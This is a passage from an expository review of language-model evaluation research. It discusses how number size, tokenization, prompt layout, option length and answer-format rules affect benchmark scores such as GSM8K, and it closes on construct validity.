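The adjustment removed the significance of the drop in four of the eight models, but it didn't remove the drop. For gemma-2b, the factor moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, which was enough for a borderline result to lose significance. Measured by the logarithm of the factor, digit load accounts for about half of the effect in Phi-3.5-mini, two-fifths in Mistral, roughly a fifth in phi-2, gemma-2b and gemma-7b-it, and almost nothing in the other three. These shares are rough because the estimates are uncertain.

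Digit load by itself predicted errors in four of the eight models. For phi-2, each extra unit of load multiplied the odds of success by 0.76. On a problem that phi-2 solves half the time, adding a zero to one number would lower the model's chance of success to about 43%.

### Handing the calculation to a computer

A more direct way to remove arithmetic is to have the model write a program and let a computer run it. The model still has to decide what to add or multiply, but it no longer works out the result. Długosz and colleagues did this by replacing the eight solved examples in the prompt with short Python functions.

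Code also changes the layout of a solution and makes the model name each quantity. To check whether those changes mattered, they wrote two code prompts and two matching prose prompts. In each pair, the structured prompt lists the given quantities and the goal before the solution. The table shows phi-2's scores in per cent.

| Prompt | Originals | New versions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's original | 60.0 | 39.7 | −20.3 |
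| Reworded prose | 45.0 | 37.0 | −8.0 |
| Structured prose | 63.0 | 46.0 | −17.0 |
| Simple code | 63.0 | 66.6 | +3.6 |
| Structured code | 66.0 | 63.8 | −2.2 |

Phi-2's accuracy still dropped sharply when the quantities were listed in prose, but the drop was small and non-significant when they were listed in code. Phi-2 evidently could set up most of the new problems it had been getting wrong. This is the study's best evidence that a model's losses were arithmetic, and phi-2 had by far the largest drop. It also suggests that the digit-load adjustment, which explained only about a fifth of phi-2's drop, misses much of what makes arithmetic hard.

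With either code prompt, larger numbers no longer had a significant effect on any of the eight models. This doesn't prove that arithmetic caused all eight drops, because five of them also stopped being significant under all four new prompts, including the prose ones, where the model still had to calculate. Długosz and colleagues take this as a sign that those five models relied partly on the familiar wording of the standard prompt, though they can't rule out a general sensitivity to format. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, they found no explanation except the repetition of learned patterns.

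Llama-3-8B is a special case because its score on the original problems fell from 55% to 21% with the reworded prose prompt, and it often gave no answer. The gap between its scores on the original and altered problems disappeared because it now failed most of both, so the missing gap isn't evidence of sound reasoning.

Gangwar and colleagues instead improved a model's arithmetic through training. They trained two copies of GPT2-Large, a 2019 model, on the same million or so general examples. They also trained one copy on about 1.3 million computer-generated calculations. They then tested both on original GSM8K problems and on versions with new numbers.

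The copy without the extra arithmetic training fell from 15.3% to 8.5%, and the copy with it fell from 22.0% to 16.3%. Gangwar and colleagues report these as relative losses of 44.4% and 25.9%. The losses are much closer in percentage points, at 6.8 and 5.7. The relative figures are more appropriate if a score is roughly the product of planning and calculating, because a model that plans better then loses more points from the same decline in calculating. On that reading, training on bare sums made the model considerably less sensitive to new numbers. It still lost about a quarter of its accuracy, perhaps because its arithmetic was still poor.

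### The case in Apple's appendix

Mirzadeh and colleagues had already argued against the arithmetic explanation. They gave two models, Gemma2-9B and Phi3-Medium, at least 1,000 bare calculations for each operation and answer length. Both were nearly perfect at addition and subtraction up to four digits and very accurate at multiplication and division.

They also checked the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its solutions. Of these, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. This is a better test than the bare calculations because it covers the arithmetic the model had to do to solve the problems.

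A difference of 0.6 points in accuracy per equation grows over a whole solution. If a solution has four equations and the errors are independent, the model gets all of them right 0.989⁴ ≈ 95.7% of the time on GSM8K and 0.983⁴ ≈ 93.4% on GSM-Symbolic. This gap accounts for 2.3 of the 7.9 points that the model lost in Apple's test. With eight equations, it would account for about 4.4 points. Arithmetic therefore probably explains part of this model's loss, most likely less than half.

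The appendix is more convincing about the problems with two added clauses. On those, Gemma2-9b-it still got 97.1% of its equations right. At that rate, even with ten equations in a solution, it should have calculated everything correctly about 75% of the time, but it solved only 41.8% of the problems. Arithmetic errors therefore can't explain most of this model's decline, although Ivanova and colleagues are right that added clauses require more operations and so create more chances for error.

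The two sides also studied different models. Apple's equation check covers one Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, and Długosz and colleagues found no effect of digit load on its close relative gemma-2-9b. The models with clear arithmetic trouble were phi-2 and Phi-3.5-mini. Both sides may be right about the models they studied, in which case the share of errors that are arithmetic varies by model.

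### What a non-significant drop means

Twelve of the 20 models in the re-analysis had no significant drop, but they may still have done worse on the new versions. Each template has 50 new versions but only one original, so the 100 original answers from each model limit the precision of the comparison, and writing more new versions would hardly help. For a model that solves 80% of problems, the margin of error on 100 questions is about ±8 percentage points. Comparing versions of the same template reduces this error, but a lot remains.

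The test could miss drops of several points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 7.1 points and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 lost 6.7, but neither drop was statistically significant. For gemma-2-27b-it, which lost 2.4 points, the plausible range for the odds factor was 0.14 to 1.81, which covers everything from a severe decline to a clear improvement.

Overall, the models seem to have done worse on the new versions. Of the 20, 19 scored lower, and the average loss was 5.3 points. But the 19 losses aren't independent pieces of evidence, because all the models were tested on the same 100 originals. If those happened to have easy numbers, every model would have scored higher on them.

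Ivanova and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion using Apple's published scores. Testing each of the 25 models separately, they found that three did significantly worse on GSM-Symbolic and one did significantly better. They then chose seven less closely related models and tested them as a group. The drop was significant for the largest models in each family (p = 0.047) but not quite for the smallest (p = 0.078). They call this weak evidence of a real decline and add that it could still come from harder numbers or from test questions in the training data.

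Two of their four individual results may rest on errors in Apple's table. It lists the same average and spread on GSM-Symbolic for Gemma-7b and its instruction-trained version, 25.6 ± 3.25, although they had scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama3-8b also share a figure, 74.6 ± 2.94. When Długosz and colleagues reran the tests, Gemma-7b scored 47.7%, barely below its score on the originals. Llama3-8b scored 47.4%, which was a drop from the originals rather than the improvement in Apple's table. Other scores also differed between the two studies, possibly because the developers had updated the models.

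The re-analysis covers only problems with new names and numbers, not those with added clauses or irrelevant remarks, where the largest drops occurred. Ivanova and colleagues found that the remarks significantly lowered the scores of all 25 models. Arithmetic is an unlikely cause, because a model that needlessly subtracts five small kiwis from 190 and answers 185 has still subtracted correctly.

The models Długosz and colleagues tested all have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is a leading commercial model. Apple's results give little reason to expect leading models to lose accuracy, since GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points when the names and numbers in problems were changed. The newer tests in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* included 1,000 of Apple's problems without irrelevant remarks, but didn't separate planning errors from calculation errors.

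### When larger numbers upset the plan

All of this assumes that bigger numbers make only the calculation harder. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) tested this in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* with GSM-Ranges, a program that varies the size of the numbers in GSM8K problems.

The 100 selected problems have one- and two-digit numbers and no division. Level 1 replaces each number with another that has the same number of digits. Level 2 uses numbers between 100 and 1,000, and each further level multiplies the range by ten, up to 10 million at level 6. In one original problem, Judy teaches 5 dance classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, with 15 students per class who pay $15 each, so she earns $7,425 a week. A level 6 version requires the same steps, but Judy teaches 3,124,213 classes each weekday and earns about $20.5 billion.

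Nine models answered 5,000 problems at each level. To sort the errors, Shrestha and colleagues used a procedure with three steps:

1. They compared the final answer with the correct one.
2. If it was wrong, GPT-4o translated the model's written solution into Python, and a computer ran the program.
3. If the program gave the correct answer, they counted the mistake as non-logical, meaning a slip in calculating or in copying a number. If the program was wrong too, they counted the mistake as logical.

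Shrestha and colleagues gave GPT-4o the numbers from the problem but not its text, because the model tended to repair faulty reasoning when it had the full text. They checked 200 cases by hand and found that the procedure had classified 197 correctly.

Calculation errors increased with larger numbers, as expected. Logical errors also increased in eight of the nine models, with almost no change in GPT-4o. Between level 1 and level 6, the logical error rate rose by 14 points for Gemma 2 2B, by 10 for WizardMath 7B and by about 4 for Phi-3 Mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most of the rise occurred by level 3. Shrestha and colleagues suggest this is because numbers above a certain size are all about equally unfamiliar to a model.

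This weakens the argument from digit load. If large numbers also cause planning errors, adjusting for digit load removes those errors from the comparison along with the arithmetic ones. Phi-3.5-mini's drop shrank by half after the adjustment, but the adjustment alone can't show whether the errors it removed were in arithmetic, planning, or both.

Shrestha and colleagues also found that models calculated much less accurately inside word problems than on bare sums. Tests of bare sums therefore underestimate how much of the lost accuracy comes from arithmetic. This problem affects Apple's 1,000-item tests and Ivanova and colleagues' estimate for the toy problem, but not Apple's check of written equations.

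The logical errors need careful interpretation because the category includes every mistake that the translated program didn't fix, whether or not the model misunderstood the problem. The largest numbers also make some stories absurd, such as one with about three million dance classes a day. A model might treat such a number as a misprint, but that wouldn't explain why most of the rise had already happened by level 3.

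The results seem to conflict with those for the code prompts, where larger numbers no longer affected accuracy. One possible explanation is that GSM-Symbolic's numbers are much smaller. Another is that Shrestha and colleagues translated solutions that models had already written in prose, while Długosz and colleagues had the models plan in code from the start. A model that writes "classes × students × price" doesn't have to keep seven-digit numbers in its working, which may prevent errors in the plan as well as in the calculation.

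### An experiment on current models

None of the studies that separate planning from calculation tested a model released after 2024. To settle the question for current models, researchers could write new problems that no model has seen and give each one in two versions, with small numbers and with large ones. The large numbers should be plausible, such as the budget of a city instead of the earnings of a dance teacher. Each model would then do three tasks with each version:

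- solve the full problem without a calculator or code
- write a program for a computer to run
- work out the bare calculation

If larger numbers lower scores on the full problems but not on the programs, the loss is arithmetic, but if they lower both, the numbers are affecting the plan. A fourth task could ask for a prose plan that repeats the actual numbers, and a computer would then carry out the plan. Comparing scores on this task with scores on the programs would show whether naming the quantities keeps larger numbers from affecting the plan, as the two earlier studies together suggest.

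The problems would have to be harder than GSM8K, since GPT-4o already scored about 95% there in 2024 and a model near 100% has little accuracy to lose. The researchers would also need many more than 100 problems. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 97% to 95%, they would need about 1,500 in each version, or somewhat fewer if they compared the answers problem by problem. With little extra work, they could also add an irrelevant remark to half of the problems. If the remark lowered scores as much for programs as for full solutions, arithmetic could not explain the drop it caused.

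## How layout, number notation and answer format move scores

Besides its size, the notation of a number can affect a model's answer. Writing 1240 as 1,240 makes a sum no harder for a person, but some models add the second version far more accurately. Setting out a question as a spreadsheet or asking for the answer in a particular structure can also change a score while the underlying problem stays the same. There are three main reasons why this happens:

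- **The model computes worse.** It misreads the new form or makes more mistakes while working with it.
- **The scorer rejects the answer.** The model may have the right result but write it in a form that the scoring program doesn't accept.
- **The setup removes the model's chance to think.** The required format leaves no room for written steps, or it switches off reasoning that the model would otherwise do.

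Researchers can often tell why a change in format lowered a model's score. Marking the same answers again with a more tolerant program shows how many right answers the first program rejected. Letting the model write out its steps shows how much answering directly lowered its score. If neither restores the score, the model is probably making more mistakes in the computation itself.

### How tokenizers cut up numbers

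A tokenizer splits text into tokens before a model reads it. Many tokenizers use byte pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair in a large sample of text until it has enough tokens. Because the merges depend only on frequency, a common number may get its own token while a rarer one is split into several.

In *bpe blues +* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist counted how the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-2 split the numbers from 0 to 9999. Numbers with one or two digits were always a single token. Of the three-digit numbers, 45% were one token and 55% were two, and nostalgebraist could find no rule for which were which. The cuts also fell in different places:

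| Number | Tokens |
|---|---|
| 485 | 48, 5 |
| 495 | 4, 95 |
| 2500 | 2500 |
| 3500 | 35, 00 |
| 4500 | 4, 500 |
| 4761 | 4, 76, 1 |

A model's input doesn't show the digits inside a token, so GPT-2 had to learn from examples such facts as 3500 being a thousand more than 2500.

Developers later made tokenizers split numbers more regularly, and *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes two ways they did this. Google's PaLM, the first two generations of Meta's Llama and the Mistral models read one digit at a time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and their tokenizer splits longer numbers into groups of three from the left. It turns 8302080 into 830, 208 and 0, whereas a person would group the digits from the right, as 8,302,080.

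### The same sums with commas

Singh and Strouse suspected that cutting numbers into tokens from the left makes addition harder. They could not choose the tokens directly, so they moved the cuts by adding commas, which works because no token in this vocabulary contains both a digit and a comma. The table shows one of their sums with both groupings.

| Grouping | First number | Second number | Sum |
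|---|---|---|---|
| From the left (no commas) | 830 208 0 | 352 945 6 | 118 315 36 |
| From the right (commas) | 8 302 080 | 3 529 456 | 11 831 536 |

When the groups start from the right, the model can add them in pairs. Here 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. If a pair came to 1,000 or more, the model would carry one to the next group.

Adding the groups in pairs doesn't work when the groups start from the left. The first pair gives 830 + 352 = 1,182, and a carry from the middle pair makes it 1,183, which is too long for one token. The first token of the answer is 118, and the leftover 3 starts the next token, 315. The final carry makes the answer longer than the numbers being added, which shifts all of its groups.

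Singh and Strouse tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 90 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, after showing them eight solved examples. Adding commas to the numbers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

The results count against two other explanations for why commas helped. One is that commas may make long numbers more familiar to the models, because they look more like numbers in ordinary text. But GPT-3.5 did about as well when the separators were spaces, full stops, dollar signs or hash signs, as in 8#302#080. The other is that commas add tokens, which might help because a model does some computation for each token. Singh and Strouse tested this by adding extra spaces around the plus and equals signs, and by putting separators where the tokenizer already split the numbers. Neither change brought accuracy close to that with commas.

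The errors also suggest that the way numbers are split into tokens matters. In a larger set of 1,300 sums without commas, GPT-3.5 got about 94% right when the answer was as long as the longer of the two numbers, but only 8% right when a final carry made the answer longer than both. In almost all the failures, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. The fourth digit starts the second token, where the leftover 3 has to go in the example above. The number of carries in a sum, which a teacher might use to measure difficulty, made no clear difference.

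Misaligned digit groups don't always cause errors, however. GPT-3.5 usually added a seven-digit number and a nine-digit number correctly, even though their groups don't line up when the tokenizer cuts from the left. It struggled mostly when the answer's groups matched neither number's.

GPT-3.5 could also add the commas itself. When the examples showed it how to rewrite each sum with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the sums already had them. Using commas only in the answer helped much less. The model could regroup the digits when it wrote them out again, but it didn't do so otherwise. The losses on sums without commas were therefore computing errors, and a model could avoid most of them if it had room to rewrite the sum first.

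### Longer numbers and later models

Buckley (2024) ran a similar test on more models, with 300 sums for each. He also tried much longer numbers, with 18 to 20 digits. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. A dash means he reported no result.

| Model | 7–9 digits, plain | 7–9 digits, commas | 18–20 digits, plain | 18–20 digits, commas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 28.3 | 100 | 0.3 | 72.7 |
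| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.3 | 97 | 35.3 | 85 |
| Llama 3 70B | 68 | 98 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 90.6 | 100 | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92 | 100 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 98.3 | 89.7 | 96.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 99 | – | 94.3 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | – | 100 | – |

Claude 2.1 still split numbers into irregular tokens, as GPT-2 did, and it gained the most from commas. Anthropic had not published its Claude 3 tokenizer, so Buckley worked out how it splits numbers by asking the model to copy "1000" and limiting the length of the reply. When the limit was one token too short for the whole number, the model returned "1", so it must group the digits from the right, as 1 and 000. Even Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, did better on plain numbers than GPT-4o. The new grouping probably helped, but Claude 3 differed from Claude 2.1 in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much.

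The newest model in either study dates from June 2024, and by then adding commas raised GPT-4o's score by only about four points on the shorter sums. Buckley expected all future models to group digits from the right. The trend suggests that commas matter little to the leading models of 2026, at least for numbers of this length, but only a new test could confirm this. It would need only a few hundred sums, with and without commas.

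Even for the older models, the effect of grouping direction on reasoning benchmarks depends on the size of the numbers. GPT-4's tokenizer encodes any number below 1,000 as one token, so grouping direction makes no difference to the $12 and 50 minutes in the Weng problem. Grouping direction also can't be why Google's Gemma models lost accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, because their tokenizer splits numbers into single digits.

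### One problem in six layouts

Layout includes the separators, spacing and letter case in a prompt. Sclar and colleagues (2024) found that changing these can move a model's score. Hua and colleagues (2025) replied that rigid answer-matching makes models seem more sensitive to such changes than they are. If a new layout leads a model to write "Option B" instead of "B", a strict scoring program may mark the answer wrong even though the model chose the same option.

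One way around this problem is to compare the probabilities a model gives to a fixed set of answers, as Hu and Frank did, so that there is no written answer to reject. *StateBench* (2026), a benchmark from the research institute Ai2, allows this comparison. It tests state tracking, which means keeping up with changes over a long text. A reader of a mystery novel does this when they remember that John gave Mary the knife just before the murder.

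Each item is a list of instructions that set or change the values of several variables, and the task is to give the final values. The lists have 8 to 64,000 instructions and four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, every instruction repeats the variable's first value, so the model only has to find that value. At the second level, instructions replace the current value, at the third they add to it, and at the hardest they swap the values of two variables.

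Ai2's paper, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), describes how the researchers wrote every item in six forms:

| Form | How an instruction gives a variable its value |
|---|---|
| Code | a <- 8 |
| Spreadsheet | Enter 8 in cell A1 |
| Cube painting | Paint cube 4 brick |
| People in rooms | Alice enters the basement |
| Status lights | Set light A to teal |
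| RULER | One of the special magic numbers for hollow is: 9931280 |

The last form copies RULER, an earlier benchmark in which models look for facts hidden in long stretches of unrelated text.

The paper confirms that the form of an item can decide whether a small model succeeds. At the easiest level, small models scored near the maximum on items in the RULER form but near chance on the same items in the spreadsheet form. Models with 7 billion parameters also handled longer lists in the RULER form than in the spreadsheet form.

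Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes its own research notes, repeated the comparison on three small public models, using 76 of the easiest items. A model got an item right if it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the other four options, so random guessing would score 20%. The table shows the results in per cent.

| Model | RULER | Code | Spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 85 | 76 | 25 |
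| SmolLM2-360M | 97 | 93 | 42 |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 100 | 100 | 88 |

This was a small test, but the gaps are large and almost all in one direction. SmolLM2-135M solved 47 items in the RULER form that it failed as spreadsheets, and solved only one as a spreadsheet that it failed in the RULER form.

These gaps arose because the models were worse at using information in the spreadsheet form. Answer-matching can't explain them, because the models didn't write anything, which also means that no form gave them more room to think than another. Scoring by probability may have other flaws, such as a preference for shorter answers, but adjusting for length moved SmolLM2-135M's spreadsheet score only from 25% to 22%. Prompt length isn't the reason either, since the RULER prompts were about twice as long as the spreadsheet ones. Foma's suggestion that the spreadsheet form is less like the text the models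 saw in training is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

These failures are weak evidence about state tracking, because at the easiest level nothing changes and a model only has to recall the first value it read. SmolLM2-360M did this 97% of the time in another form, but someone who had tested it only with spreadsheets might have concluded that it rarely could.

In their main results for pretrained models, Ai2's researchers report each model's best score across the six forms. This makes the models look better than they would to a user working with only one form, but it also makes their failures more convincing. When instructions swapped values, every one of these models scored at chance even in its best form, so an unlucky choice of layout can't explain those scores. The paper identifies difficulty level, list length and model size as the main influences on accuracy.

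Ai2 also tested four leading models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna), which had to write out the final values instead of choosing among five answers. All four did well at the two easier levels but fell to chance at the two harder ones once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The paper breaks down scores by form only for the smaller models, so it doesn't show whether spreadsheets are harder than other forms for the leading models.

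### Choosing among options

Multiple choice removes the risk that a scorer will reject an oddly written answer, but the wording of the options can also affect which one the model picks. In *Stress Testing Generalization*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length by having GPT-4o lengthen only the right option or only one wrong option, with instructions not to hint at the answer. For a question about the capital of France, "Paris" might become "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine". The table shows each model's original MMLU score in per cent and the change in percentage points when each type of option was lengthened.

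| Model | Original score | Change with right option longer | Change with one wrong option longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3 | +28.7 | −24.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.7 | +16.4 | −18.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.4 | +8.7 | −9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5 | +20.1 | −11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.8 | +14.8 | −8.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.5 | +10.7 | −5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 85.2 | +4.5 | −1.9 |

Every model tended to choose the longer option, and the smallest did so most. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored about 60 on the original questions. One change raised its score by 29 points to 89, and another lowered it by 24 points to 36. The drop from 89 to 36 that Zhao and colleagues describe is therefore the difference between two changed versions of the test.

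People checked 100 of the lengthened examples and found a change of meaning in only one. Some of the extra text may still have given the models a reason to choose an option, since true details make an answer sound better informed. A student who has to guess might also pick the more detailed option. Whatever the reason, a format change such as lengthening the right option can raise a score without any improvement in the model's knowledge or reasoning.

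The amount of added text also mattered. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose to 70.0% when the longer versions had at most 10 words and to 84.0% when they had at least 20. Lengthening a wrong option further didn't steadily lower the score, which was 64.5% with the shortest versions and between 60% and 62% with the longer ones.

Zhao and colleagues then turned the multiple-choice questions into true/false questions. Each became two statements, one with the right answer and one with a randomly chosen wrong answer, and the model had to judge both correctly. Random guessing scores 25%, the same as with four options, but GPT-4o's score on MMLU fell from 84.7% to 59.5%, and Qwen2.5 72B's from 84.0% to 69.1%.

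The two tests differ more than their guessing rates suggest. A model that assigns Paris a somewhat higher probability than Berlin can pick Paris from a list, even if neither probability is high. To judge two separate statements, it also needs a threshold for how probable an answer must be to count as true. Having to judge both statements correctly lowers the score further. If GPT-4o's judgements on the two statements were independent, a score of 59.5% would mean that it judged about 77% of single statements correctly, because 0.77² ≈ 0.59.

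GPT-4o passed both versions of 56.8% of the questions, and these made up about 95% of the questions it passed as true/false. Of the questions it failed as multiple choice, it passed about 18% as true/false, which is fewer than guessing would give. The true/false test therefore seems to have been mostly a stricter version of the multiple-choice test. Zhao and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that models lack knowledge that carries over from one format to another. It could also mean that many of GPT-4o's correct multiple-choice answers rested on partial knowledge, which is enough to compare options but not to judge each one separately. The study covered only models that answered without a chain of thought, so it doesn't show whether reasoning first would close the gap.

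### Strict answers and strict scorers

When a model has to supply its own answer, the scorer needs a rule for finding it. In their study of running totals, which had a 16-token limit, Hou and colleagues gave credit only if an answer contained exactly one number and that number was right.

Such a rule could turn many right answers into failures, so Hou and colleagues counted wrong and rejected answers separately. On lists of 100 changes, the 18 models gave 360 answers, of which 3 were correct, 326 consisted of one wrong number, perhaps with some text around it, and 31 broke the rule. Even if all 31 had contained the right number, the models would still have failed more than 90% of the items, so the rule caused few of the failures on these lists.

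Answer format was a much bigger problem for some models on shorter lists. Claude Opus 4.5 got 14 of the 60 main items right with the standard instructions. Hou and colleagues then made the instructions firmer, telling the model, among other things, to give only the requested number and no explanation. With the same token limit and scoring rule, Opus got 52 items right. It evidently could keep track of most of these totals without written steps. Its first score was most likely low because it started to explain its answers and then ran out of tokens or mentioned more than one number.

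The firmer instructions hardly affected GPT-5.2, whose score went from 56 to 57. GPT-5.2 had originally scored four times as high as Opus 4.5, but most of that difference came from how closely each model followed the answer rule rather than how good it was at the task.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a similar problem on the longer lists, where the token limit cut off all 140 of its answers, so its score of zero there doesn't measure how well it can keep count.

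### Answers as code

Many programs need answers in a fixed structure, commonly JSON, a notation with named fields. Hou and colleagues cite work by Tam and colleagues (2024) as evidence that restrictions on the output format can affect reasoning accuracy. This could happen, for example, when the structure puts the answer before any explanation. A model that writes the fields in order would then have to give its answer before it had worked anything out.

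Code is a more demanding structure, but it also takes over the arithmetic. Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, tested five models on 85 algebra problems. In one of them, George rides out of town on a bus at 20 miles per hour, walks back at 3 miles per hour and is away for six hours. The question is how far he went. Nath and colleagues gave the models each problem in three forms:

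- a story, such as the one about George
- an equation, here x(1/20 + 1/3) = 6
- the same equation in words, beginning "Starting with some number"

The model had to answer in two formats. In the direct version, it had to give only the final answer. In the code version, it had to write a short Python program between set markers, with no other text, and a computer ran the program.

The solution to George's equation is 360/23, or about 15.65 miles. In the direct version, the scorer allowed no rounding, so a model that solved the problem but wrote 15.65 would have been marked wrong. The story is also less clear than the equation, where x is the distance one way. A model that could solve the equation might still fail the story, because it could reasonably answer how far George went with the length of the whole trip.

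Accuracy varied between the three forms in both versions of the test, and writing code didn't consistently reduce the variation. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the gap between the best and worst forms grew.

Switching to code had a small overall effect. Nath and colleagues measured it with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, and found 0.073 for stories, 0.058 for equations and 0.032 for equations in words. With equal numbers of answers in both versions, a V of 0.073 means accuracy differed by at most about 7 percentage points. The differences for stories and equations were statistically significant, but the tests probably overstate the certainty because the answers are far from independent. The reported figures imply about 2,500 answers for each form, all from the same five models and 85 problems.

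The code version is more useful for showing why models fail. Nath and colleagues separated programs that broke the answer rules, programs that crashed and programs that ran but gave a wrong result. The most common type of failure varied greatly between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly failed by breaking the rules, for example by leaving out markers, and its mathematics was often right or nearly right. A single accuracy score would count all of these failures as bad mathematics. Broken rules still matter to someone who needs working code, but the remedy would be clearer instructions or a more tolerant program for extracting the code, rather than better algebra.

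### When the format switches off reasoning

An answer format can also change how a model works before it writes anything. A recent example is PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench leaderboard* (2026), which ranks 46 models by how accurately they calculate taxes and benefits for 100 American households. To get answers in a consistent structure, PolicyEngine used a setting that forced many of the models to reply through a tool call, a message with fixed fields that a program can process.

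For three Claude models, forcing the tool call also switched off extended thinking, the reasoning they can do before they answer. PolicyEngine reran them on "auto", which let the model decide when to use the tool. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0% with the forced call and 90.0% on auto, which would move it from 20th place to 10th.

The missing reasoning may not explain the whole difference, because the way of delivering the answer changed too. A fourth model, Claude Fable 5.1, gives some idea of how much that matters. It doesn't accept forced calls, so it had answered in JSON and had been able to reason. Switching it to the automatic tool call, where it could also reason, raised its score from 90.8% to 91.7%. That is a difference of at most about 16 answers out of 1,800 (18 amounts for each of 100 households), and a second run might give a different result. If the delivery method has a similarly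 small effect on Opus 5, most of its six-point gain came from being able to reason.

PolicyEngine kept the original scores on the leaderboard, marked the reruns beside them and said the next version would use the automatic setting for every model. The 84.0% is still the right figure for a company whose software forces Opus 5 to answer through a tool call. The 90.0% is fairer for comparing how well models can work out a household's taxes, because it includes the reasoning that Opus 5 would normally do.

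## Whether a test's name matches what it measures

In Singh and Strouse's tests, commas alone made GPT-3.5 much better at adding long numbers, so its score without them did not measure only arithmetic. The same doubt applies to the arithmetic tasks that OpenAI gave GPT-3 in 2020, and to any test called "reasoning". A test's name describes what its makers wanted to measure, and showing that they succeeded takes evidence.

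In his 1976 essay "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against trusting the names given to AI programs. A researcher who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND may mislead readers, and himself, into thinking that it understands. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". He suggested renaming the procedure G0034 and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it understood. One of his examples was the General Problem Solver, a program from the late 1950s, which he thought should have been called "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

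If OpenAI had named GSM8K "Test 34", its scores would still measure how often a model gets the right number for a short grade-school math problem, but anyone who wanted to call that reasoning would have to argue for it.

In 1904, the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the jingle fallacy, which is assuming that two tests measure the same ability because they share a name. Truman Kelley added the jangle fallacy in 1927, which is assuming that two tests measure different abilities because their names differ.

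*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) compared the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater. Two of the tasks, "Penguins in a table" and "Reasoning about colored objects", have names that suggest different tests, but the models ranked in almost the same order on both (a rank correlation of 0.93). The two tasks probably measure much the same ability, since both involve looking up attributes in a list.

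Kearns illustrates the jingle fallacy with a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, which classed GSM8K as mathematical reasoning and two other tests, bAbI and Dyck, as deductive reasoning. Across 29 models, scores on bAbI and Dyck grouped with scores on tests of reading and factual knowledge rather than with GSM8K scores. The sample was small and the statistical model fitted poorly, so this only weakly suggests that the two kinds of "reasoning" differ.

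### How benchmark makers support their names

Bean and colleagues examined how well researchers justify what they say their benchmarks measure. Their 29 expert reviewers read 445 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Of the benchmarks in these papers, 18.5% were about reasoning.

| What the paper does | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
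|---|---|
| Defines the ability it tests | 78.2% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results | 16.0% |

The reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. The third row matters for the jingle fallacy because we can't tell whether two reasoning benchmarks measure the same thing without comparing them.

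These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers who read the same paper agreed moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K to show how their advice would apply to a reasoning benchmark. They consider it a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but want more clarity when people move from "math problems" to "logical reasoning", which is easy to do. Cobbe and colleagues wrote of "informal reasoning", while Mirzadeh and colleagues drew conclusions about logical reasoning from altered versions of the same problems. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't automatically support the other.

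Two of their suggestions would make what GSM8K measures match its label more closely. One is to rate how much reading and how much logical reasoning each problem requires. The other is to let models answer with an expression that the scoring program evaluates, which would remove most of the arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues did something similar in their test with Weng's pay.

A high score on HellaSwag, one of the most widely used tests of commonsense reasoning, might not reflect any commonsense reasoning. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) reports that models can instead exploit accidental patterns in the test's items.

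### Checking a name against the answers

One way to check whether a test's name matches what it measures is to compare its scores with scores on other tests. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other, and the two sets of scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography quiz. Kearns explains that if all three sets correlate equally well, there is no evidence of a distinct mathematical ability.

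A benchmark's total score can hide the fact that its items measure different abilities, so researchers also compare individual items. Jiang and colleagues note that professional standards for human testing already ask developers who report one total to show that the items form a coherent set. A simple warning sign is an item that strong models get wrong as often as weak ones.

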